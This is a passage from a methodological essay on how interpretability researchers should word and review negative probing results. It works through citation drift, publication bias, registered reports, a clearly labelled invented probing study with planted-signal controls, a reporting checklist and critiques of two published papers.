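It is less clear that incentives are to blame. Murphy and colleagues think the most obvious explanation is a sincere error: authors mistakenly believe that a non-significant result means no effect. They also mention the appeal of striking results. If overstatement were rewarded, one might expect articles that overstate to be cited more. Murphy and colleagues estimated that these articles had 18 fewer citations, with an interval from 46 fewer to 8 more, which is some evidence against a large reward in citations. The estimate cannot show whether overstating helped an article get accepted,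 because the sample included only published articles.

Researchers who use probes can mistake a non-significant score for a score at chance, and they can also take a probe's failure as evidence that the model lacks the information. The psychology and animal studies measured only the first mistake. The inference that Hupkes and colleagues drew from low accuracy in 2018 is an example of the second, and error rates from other fields don't show how common that mistake is.

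### How citations drop the rest

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which researchers cited the limits of old language models as limits of current ones. The cases are now dated, but they show how citations can drop the last remaining conditions on a negative result, such as which model was tested.

In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding certain text to reading-comprehension passages could make software, but not people, answer incorrectly. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019, a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on that harder set. Bowman found that later, highly cited papers used the 2017 result to describe deep learning systems in general without saying which systems Jia and Liang had tested, including one from 2020 that referred to "current deep learning systems".

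Absence claims were overstated partly because analysis papers lagged behind new models. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could study with nearly the same code, scored 96%. Someone who read the analysis papers alongside the latest announcements would have been comparing older models' weaknesses with newer models' strengths.

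Some test sets consist only of questions that a particular model got wrong, so a low score on them partly reflects how they were selected. Bowman found papers that cited such scores as evidence that language models ignore negation or struggle with numerical reasoning, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

A null probing result can become outdated because models improve or because probes do. Zhu and colleagues' probes read numbers only roughly from language models, but a year later Kadlčík and colleagues read them almost perfectly from most of the models they tested. Anyone who cited the earlier work as showing that language models store numbers imprecisely would be mistaking a limit of two probe designs for a fact about models.

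Bowman attributes underclaiming mainly to a reaction against hype, which is a different motive from the wish to publish. The cases are also hand-picked, so they show that such citations occur, including in award-winning work, but not how often.

### Pressure in the other direction

Authors also overstate positive claims, which are more common than absence claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often describe a correlation as if they had shown a cause. Their example is a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. Its success shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Similarly, a failed probe at that layer does not show that the model has no representation of refusal.

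Many null results, meanwhile, are never reported. Lee cites a study by Franco and colleagues, which found that researchers had not written up about two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments. If people who run probes behave similarly, the literature as a whole will make properties look more common in models than they are.

This is consistent with the argument about overstated absence, because a literature can overstate how many properties are present and still be least reliable when it reports absence. In the invented example, the probes give about 44 positive results. Suppose that authors publish all of those but only one in five of the surprising nulls. Readers would see about 44 reports of presence and 5 of absence, and might conclude that 90% of the properties are present, when the true figure is 70%. Yet about four of the five reports of absence would be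 wrong.

Nobody appears to have counted how often probing papers overstate an absence, so it is unknown whether they fit this picture. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but gives no count. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers, two of them on probing, and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two other coders, working from titles, abstracts and publication details, found no such section in a further audit of 30 papers. But Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, do not offer their figures as an estimate for the field, and did not count negative claims.

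Farrar and colleagues' study of animal research could be repeated for probing with little change. Researchers would collect papers that contain a failed probe and compare how the finding is worded in the results, abstract, title and a sample of later citations. They would also record whether each paper had a margin, an upper bound and a positive control. Without that information, they could measure how the wording changes but not whether the original wording was justified.

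### Deciding on publication before the results

In a registered report, authors submit their question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. Of the ordinary articles, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain part of this gap. But authors choose the format and may prefer it for hypotheses they doubt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of early acceptance.

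Early acceptance would remove the reward for surprise in a probing study, since reviewers would approve the key-story experiment without knowing whether the probe would fail. They could also ask for a larger test set or a planted signal while there was still time to add one. But probes take little compute, so researchers could look at the results before submitting the plan. Reviewers could reduce that risk by requiring test stories written after acceptance.

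Early acceptance does not determine how authors word the abstract, and preregistration without early acceptance seems to do little about that problem. In Briggs and colleagues' data, 6.3% of the abstracts of preregistered articles reported only nulls, more than three times the overall rate. But only 0.64%, or about seven of 1,098, claimed to rule out a meaningful effect, which was hardly higher than the overall rate.

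A smaller change is to report standard errors instead of p-values. Chopra and colleagues found that reporting p-values made the penalty for null results 3.7 points larger, though the interval ran from 0.6 points smaller to 7.9 larger. The effect on perceived quality was clearer, at about a third of a standard deviation. Probing papers could similarly give the interval for the probe's accuracy in the abstract, so that readers could also see how large a signal the study could have missed.

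### Correcting absence claims after publication

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a peer-reviewed section of the main conferences for work that challenges earlier papers. It argues that the largest conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper and cannot force its authors to withdraw it. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where nobody referees the dispute, or to smaller venues that fewer people read. One critique published in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples that it criticises. Under the proposal, researchers could take part in reviewing critiques of their own papers.

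Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot and acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about critiques after publication. So there is no figure for refutations to compare with the 96% and 44% for registered reports.

Such a track would suit broad absence claims, because a single working probe is enough to refute them. Nanda and colleagues refuted one just by relabelling the squares of the Othello board. The track could also encourage new overstated absence claims, because an author whose probe fails to find a property that someone else has reported would have a reason to present the failure as a refutation. Reviewers would need to ask whether that probe could have detected the property.

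## Writing and reviewing a complete negative report

This example study and all its numbers are invented. A team wants a monitor that uses a language model's activations to read who ends up with an object in two-character stories, such as the ones about Anna, Ben and the key. The model, Model M, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. The monitor would take the majority answer from 25 independent readings of the same fact, so a reading that is right only 60% of the time would still be useful.

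The team sets its margin at the signal strength that would let an ideal linear probe, trained on unlimited data, reach 60% accuracy. Assuming unlimited data makes sense because the team could always write more stories later. It registers the plan before running any probes.

### The invented study

Anna ends up with the object in half the stories, and the last person named has it in half of them, so guessing and always choosing the last person named both score 50%. The team checks 300 labels by hand and finds no errors. This puts the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, so the accuracy ceiling is close to 100%.

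The team trains 128 linear probes, one for each of the 32 layers at each of four positions: the last mention of the object, the last name, the last verb and the final full stop. They train each probe on 40,000 stories and test it on 4,000 others, each with its own plot.

The team runs two positive controls. The first uses the object in each story, which is a key in half the stories and a coin in the rest, as recorded in the same label file. Probes for this difference score above 95% in every cell, so the labels match the activations. For the second, the team plants a signal at the margin, which an ideal linear reader would classify with 60% accuracy, and reruns the whole analysis 200 times in each cell. The trained probes classify it with about 56% accuracy. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derived a formula for the accuracy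 lost to limited training data, and their formula also gives 56%.

On the real labels, the highest test score in any cell is 52.1%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 53.4%. When the team asks Model M at the end of a story who has the object, its answer is correct 84% of the time.

### Why this supports the linear claim

The score of 52.1% is unremarkable because the best of 128 independent cells with no signal would typically score about 52%, although the same score from a single cell tested alone would be significantly above chance (p = 0.004). So the team has a null result, and the next question is how large a signal it rules out.

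If the holder were readable at the 60% margin in the best cell, the trained probe's true accuracy there would be about 56%, but the upper bound from the data is 53.4%. By Wang and Jiang's formula, a trained probe at 53.4% corresponds to an ideal reader at about 57%, which is still below the margin.

The other 127 cells scored no higher on the same number of test stories, so their bounds are no higher. Because every cell has to pass, the team does not need to correct for the number of cells. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) states the same rule.

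The evidence covers linear probes for "Anna or Ben" at four positions. The team did not try labels such as "first person named", and a reviewer should ask for them, since a monitor could easily convert that answer into a name. The planted signal was also only a constant shift along one direction. Truong notes the same limitation in the training-state study, where the calibration bounds sensitivity only for the class of signal injected.

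### The same scores with less training data or no planted signal

If the team had only 1,000 training stories and got the same test scores, the upper bound on the best trained probe would still be 53.4%. But a probe trained on a signal planted at the margin would now score only about 51%, so the data could not exclude a signal of that size. A trained probe at 53.4% would correspond to an ideal reader at about 66%. Someone who compared 53.4% directly with the 60% margin would miss this and wrongly conclude that the signal was absent.

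Now suppose the team had all 40,000 training stories but never planted a signal. The formula would still predict 56%, but it assumes that each class is Gaussian with the same spread and that the probe is fitted as the theory describes. Too strong a penalty on the weights could remove a weak signal even if the key-or-coin control passed easily, so the team wouldn't know whether this pipeline could detect a signal near the limit. *SeqMaestro* applies the same rule to its searches for sequence features, where an empty result is informative only if the analysis recovers a planted effect of comparable size.

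| Version of the study | Score of a signal at the margin | Highest upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 training stories, planted signal | 56% | 53.4% | Absent up to the margin |
| 1,000 training stories, planted signal | 51% | 53.4% | Inconclusive |
| 40,000 training stories, no planted signal | Unknown | 53.4% | Not measured |

The real-label scores are identical in all three versions, so a reader who saw only those scores could not tell which verdict was right.

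### Three ways to write the conclusion

The overstated version is short:

> Language models do not keep track of who holds an object.

The team tested one model, one kind of story and one family of probes. The sentence is also false for Model M, which names the holder correctly in 84% of stories. Perhaps the model computes the answer only when asked, or stores it somewhere the team did not probe.

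A nervous author might retreat to this:

> We found no clear evidence that the model represents possession, although the information may be present in another form and further research is needed.

The sentence is true, but it would be equally true if the team had tested 20 stories or accidentally shuffled its labels. It leaves out the study's main findings, the 53.4% and the 56%. No later result could contradict it, so nobody can build on it or correct it.

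The exact version takes longer:

> Any linear signal for whether Anna or Ben ends up with the object is too weak for an ideal linear probe to reach 60% accuracy at any of Model M's 32 layers, at the four token positions we tested. This assumes a signal of the kind we planted. We did not test nonlinear probes or other positions. The model usually names the right person when asked.

A linear probe that reaches 65% in one of those cells would refute this claim, but a nonlinear probe would not, even if it reached 90%.

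### Sentences for the title, abstract and results

A title has little room for conditions, but it can name the probe family and the model and suggest that the search was limited. The numbers belong in the abstract because many readers read no further.

| Place | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Title | No useful linear signal for who holds an object at four token positions in Model M |
| Abstract | The best of 128 linear probes scored 52.1% (one-sided 95% upper bound 53.4%), while a planted signal that an ideal linear reader would get 60% right scored about 56%. |
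| Results | In every cell, the upper bound was below the average score of the signal planted there. After correction for 128 cells, no score differed detectably from chance. |

The abstract should also include the two sentences from the exact conclusion that state its limits. If space is short, the author can cut the background first.

Medicine has stock sentences for reporting negative results. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces a set that Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has adopted. Reviewers choose the wording based on the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. When certainty is high and the effect is unimportant, they can write that a treatment "results in little to no difference in outcome" or simply that it "does not reduce" the outcome. Probing has no shared definition of an unimportant effect, so a probing paper that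 used wording like "does not reduce" would also need to state the margin below which it counts an effect as unimportant.

### Three verdicts

Researchers can call a signal "absent up to the margin" only if they set the margin in advance, measured the score for a signal of that size, and found an upper bound below that score in every cell. They could then write, for example, "Any linear signal for X in these cells is too weak for an ideal linear probe to reach 60%."

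A study with no registered margin can still publish its bound. For example, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, did not specify a smallest effect of interest in its plan, so it reports which effects the intervals exclude and does not formally claim equivalence.

"Inconclusive" describes a study whose known sensitivity is too low to answer the question. The team with 1,000 training stories could write, "We did not detect X. A signal at the margin would have produced a score of about 51%, which is below our upper bound of 53.4%, so we cannot rule it out."

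Panthi and Abdelfattah write that the nulls from six control studies of AI agents "cannot be interpreted as equivalence". The observed differences were no larger than 2.63 percentage points, but the smallest differences the studies could reliably detect were 17 to 23 points.

It also helps to name the missing experiment. None of the methods Zhang and Yao tried for predicting listeners' physiological responses to sound reached a third of the attainable score. In the abstract, they say that they did not measure a learning curve and call the result "not a demonstration that the information is absent".

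"Not measured" applies when nobody knows what the study could have detected, because it had no suitable control, the control failed, or the headroom was too small. One possible wording is "We ran probes for X but did not establish what they could detect, so their scores are not evidence about whether Model M encodes X."

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applies this verdict one site at a time. The study alters a model's activations and tests whether the model can report the change. If a linear probe finds almost no trace of the change at a site, the main analysis excludes that site, because a missing report there would not be evidence about the model's ability to report. The paper treats the probe's score as a lower bound on the information available, so it classes an excluded site as one where the test could not be run properly, not as a failure by the model.

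*CONFIRM* (2026), a partial parallel from brain imaging, describes a system that checks claims from automated analyses against thresholds fixed beforehand. It labels a claim that fails as fragile, underpowered or not replicated. None of these labels means "absent", so a failed discovery never becomes a negative claim by default. However, the system's power check needs a reference effect, and the literature had none for any claim in the paper's benchmark, so every check used a default of 0.3 standard deviations. Probing studies will often lack a reference effect too, and a default margin is a poor substitute for one based on the research question.

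### What to report

The first eight rows apply to any failed probe. The rest are for authors who want to claim that a signal is absent up to a margin.

| Needed for | Report | False absence it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Every null | Model version and the exact point where the activations were saved | The code read a different layer |
| Every null | How the labels were coded and checked | The model uses other terms, or the labels are wrong |
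| Every null | Probe family, settings and whether training converged | A badly fitted probe missed the signal |
| Every null | Every cell tried, including failed runs | The signal is in a cell nobody tested |
| Every null | Numbers of training items, test items and independent groups | There was too little data to learn or detect the signal |
| Every null | The baseline and its score | The property is readable, but the baseline does equally well |
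| Every null | The score in each cell with its interval | A wide interval passes for a score of zero |
| Every null | An easy positive control using the same files | A software fault put every score at chance |
| Strong negative claim | The margin, the reason for it and when it was set | A useful signal counts as negligible |
| Strong negative claim | Floor and ceiling | The data left no room for any probe to succeed |
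| Strong negative claim | The score of a signal planted at the margin | The pipeline misses signals of the size that matters |
| Strong negative claim | An upper bound below that score in every cell | One promising cell disappears into an average |
| Strong negative claim | A learning curve | More training data would have revealed the signal |
| Strong negative claim | Other label codings, and larger probes if the claim goes beyond linear ones | The signal has a form these probes cannot read |
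| Strong negative claim | The model's own answers, where it can give them | The model has the information but the probes cannot find it |

Authors who leave out the planted signal should at least print the smallest detectable signal next to the null, as Braun recommends.

Medical journals have long had a list like this, an extension to the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials. It covers trials meant to show that a treatment is equivalent to another or not meaningfully worse. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* (Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues, 2012) examined 209 such trials published in 2009, after the extension came out. Of the reports, 94% stated the margin, but only 24% justified it, and 85% gave a confidence interval. Even so, 21% drew a conclusion that was wrong or incomprehensible. Authors seem to find it much easier to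 state a margin than to justify one, so a reviewer short of time should check the justification first.

### Does this burden negative results unfairly?

A researcher whose probe fails could complain about having to fill in fifteen rows when a colleague whose probe works needs only one good score. The complaint is partly right, because one working probe can show that a property is readable, while a claim that the property is absent covers every probe in the family and every cell.

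Most of the first eight rows would also improve a positive report, and positive claims need checks of their own. According to Hai and Li, control tasks test whether a positive finding is trustworthy, and a power analysis shows when a null finding is informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed that probes can produce plausible findings even on networks with random weights.

Garg re-examined a well-known positive claim, that language models represent the truth of a statement along a single direction. On two sets of statements comparing numbers, a classifier that saw only short sequences of characters and words scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a successful probe on those statements is little evidence for the claim. The original researchers also tested whether their probes transferred to statements about Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97 on that test, while Garg's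 text classifier scored only 0.49, so the transfer result is much better evidence.

Some proposals are useful for both failed and successful probes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks researchers to show that a method recovers a known mechanism, such as one in a transformer compiled from a program, before they use it on a model whose mechanisms are unknown. It also asks them to provide enough detail, in a standard format, for an auditor to recompute the statistics.

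The more serious danger is that reviewers will use the table to reject null results, when researchers already leave many of them unwritten. Authors should use the table to decide how to word a null result, but it is a bad guide to whether a journal should publish one. Even a report with only the first eight rows and the verdict "inconclusive" helps the next team decide where to look and how much data to collect.

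### Two published reports

Two papers handle negative results with unusual care. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) set a criterion for success before running the null comparisons. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) reported the outcomes of 141 hypotheses and separated the negative ones from the inconclusive ones.

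| | Yen | Kendiukhov |
|---|---|---|
| Activations examined | Layers 8–28 of one model, at the end of each claim | Mainly all 12 layers of one model, averaged for each gene |
| Criterion | Beat the null probes in at least half the layers | Both data splits and all tissues for a "robust" finding; no stated line between negative and inconclusive |
| Baselines | Random directions and shuffled labels | Four kinds of control, plus a combined audit |
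| Uncertainty | Intervals that resample whole people | P-values and distances from the controls |
| Evidence of sensitivity | Probes trained directly on the claims | Positive findings on the same activations |
| Margin, power, planted signal | None | None |

Some fact-checking software first asks a language model to split a passage into short claims. Yen studied cases where the model alters a claim to match its own memory. When Yen changed a year in biographies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct contradicted the text in 4.3% of claims if the instruction invited corrections, and in at most 0.5% under five other instructions. Yen then tested whether a probe trained on a standard dataset of conflicts between a text and a model's memory also detected these altered claims. If it did, the two kinds of conflict might share a mechanism.

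The probe's AUC reached 0.94 against ordinary claims and 0.98 in a tighter comparison between 108 claims with the original year and 62 with the changed one. But at the same layer, random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 in the tighter comparison. Yen had decided beforehand that the probe must beat the null probes in at least half of the 21 layers, but it beat the random directions in no more than two and the shuffled-label probes in no more than five. Yen concludes that the claim of a transferable signal at most layers "is not supported".

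This wording is right because it withdraws a positive claim without asserting the opposite, which the data could not support. Random directions reached 0.91 at that layer, so a probe with a true AUC of 0.85 would count as a failure. Probes trained directly on the claims scored 0.96 to 1.00 in both comparisons, which rules out many software faults but does not show how strong a shared signal would have to be for the transfer test to detect it. By the table's categories, a claim that the two kinds of conflict share no signal would be "not measured". Yen could measure it by planting the same direction in the training activations and the claims, then finding the strength at which the probe beats the random directions.

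Yen calls one comparison uninformative because it uses only 100 shuffled-label probes. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.01, which cannot be significant after correction for 21 layers.

The paper also contains a good example of a false null. On a second model, Mistral, the probe scored 0.534, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.59, but the software had mistakenly inserted the beginning-of-text marker twice. The score changed after Yen fixed this, but Yen does not interpret the new score because he had run no null probes for Mistral. Yen also withdraws an earlier claim about how large a model must be to show transfer, which implied that smaller models show none and was based on a single layer.

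A reviewer would still ask Yen to fix an inconsistency between the abstract and the conclusion. After correction for the number of layers, only the last layer beats random directions, and whether it does depends on how Yen draws them. Yen reports in the abstract that it beats them under one of two ways of drawing them, but in the conclusion under two of three.

In Kendiukhov's much broader study, an AI agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the geometry of scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Many of the tests were not ordinary probes, but they raise the same problem of what a failure shows. About 70 hypotheses were "decisively negative", 30 inconclusive and 40 at least partly positive. Publishing all of them helps readers, since most researchers would have reported only the last group.

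The paper does not explain what makes a negative result decisive. The main requirement was that an effect exceed the 95th percentile of its controls, and an effect that falls short is a null result. One group of hypotheses raised the AUC in all 24 tests, by 0.079 on average, but none of its six data splits met the requirement. The controls could account for this gain, so it is not evidence for the proposed structure, but it is hardly decisive evidence against that structure either. Stricter controls make positive claims more reliable, but they also make failures more common, and the paper gives no upper bounds to show which effects those failures rule out.

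At least one of the listed negative results contains a signal. Kendiukhov expected connections with high curvature, a geometric measure, to link a gene to its regulator more often than others. The AUC was 0.34 to 0.39, well below chance, so reversing the prediction would give 0.61 to 0.66. Kendiukhov notes that this is the opposite of the hypothesis. The result refutes the predicted direction but does not show that curvature carries no information about regulation.

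Kendiukhov does note an important limit, that the databases of known gene regulation are incomplete, so some negatives may reflect missing labels. Kendiukhov acknowledges that this could also help explain why the signals held up in immune tissue but weakened in lung. Baseline scores can also vary between datasets. In Garg's work on scGPT, which tested a different target, a baseline that used only each cell's sequencing depth reached an R² of 0.60 on one dataset and 0.13 on another. A weaker result in lung is therefore hard to attribute to the model without a floor and ceiling for each tissue.

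The most overstated claim is that individual genes cannot be matched between the two models. Nineteen methods picked the right gene less than 1% of the time, and Kendiukhov calls this "an intrinsic property of these models", adding in a table that gene-level translation between them is impossible. But the same paper reports that canonical correlation analysis picked the right gene 72% of the time. That method starts from genes already paired across the models, which may have made its task easier, but the paper does not reconcile the two results. If the 72% holds for genes left out of the fitting, translation is possible and the nineteen methods failed to find it. Otherwise, the paper still has no positive control for those methods. An accurate version would be "Nineteen methods failed to match genes between scGPT and Geneformer, one other method matched 72%, and we have not established why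 they differ."
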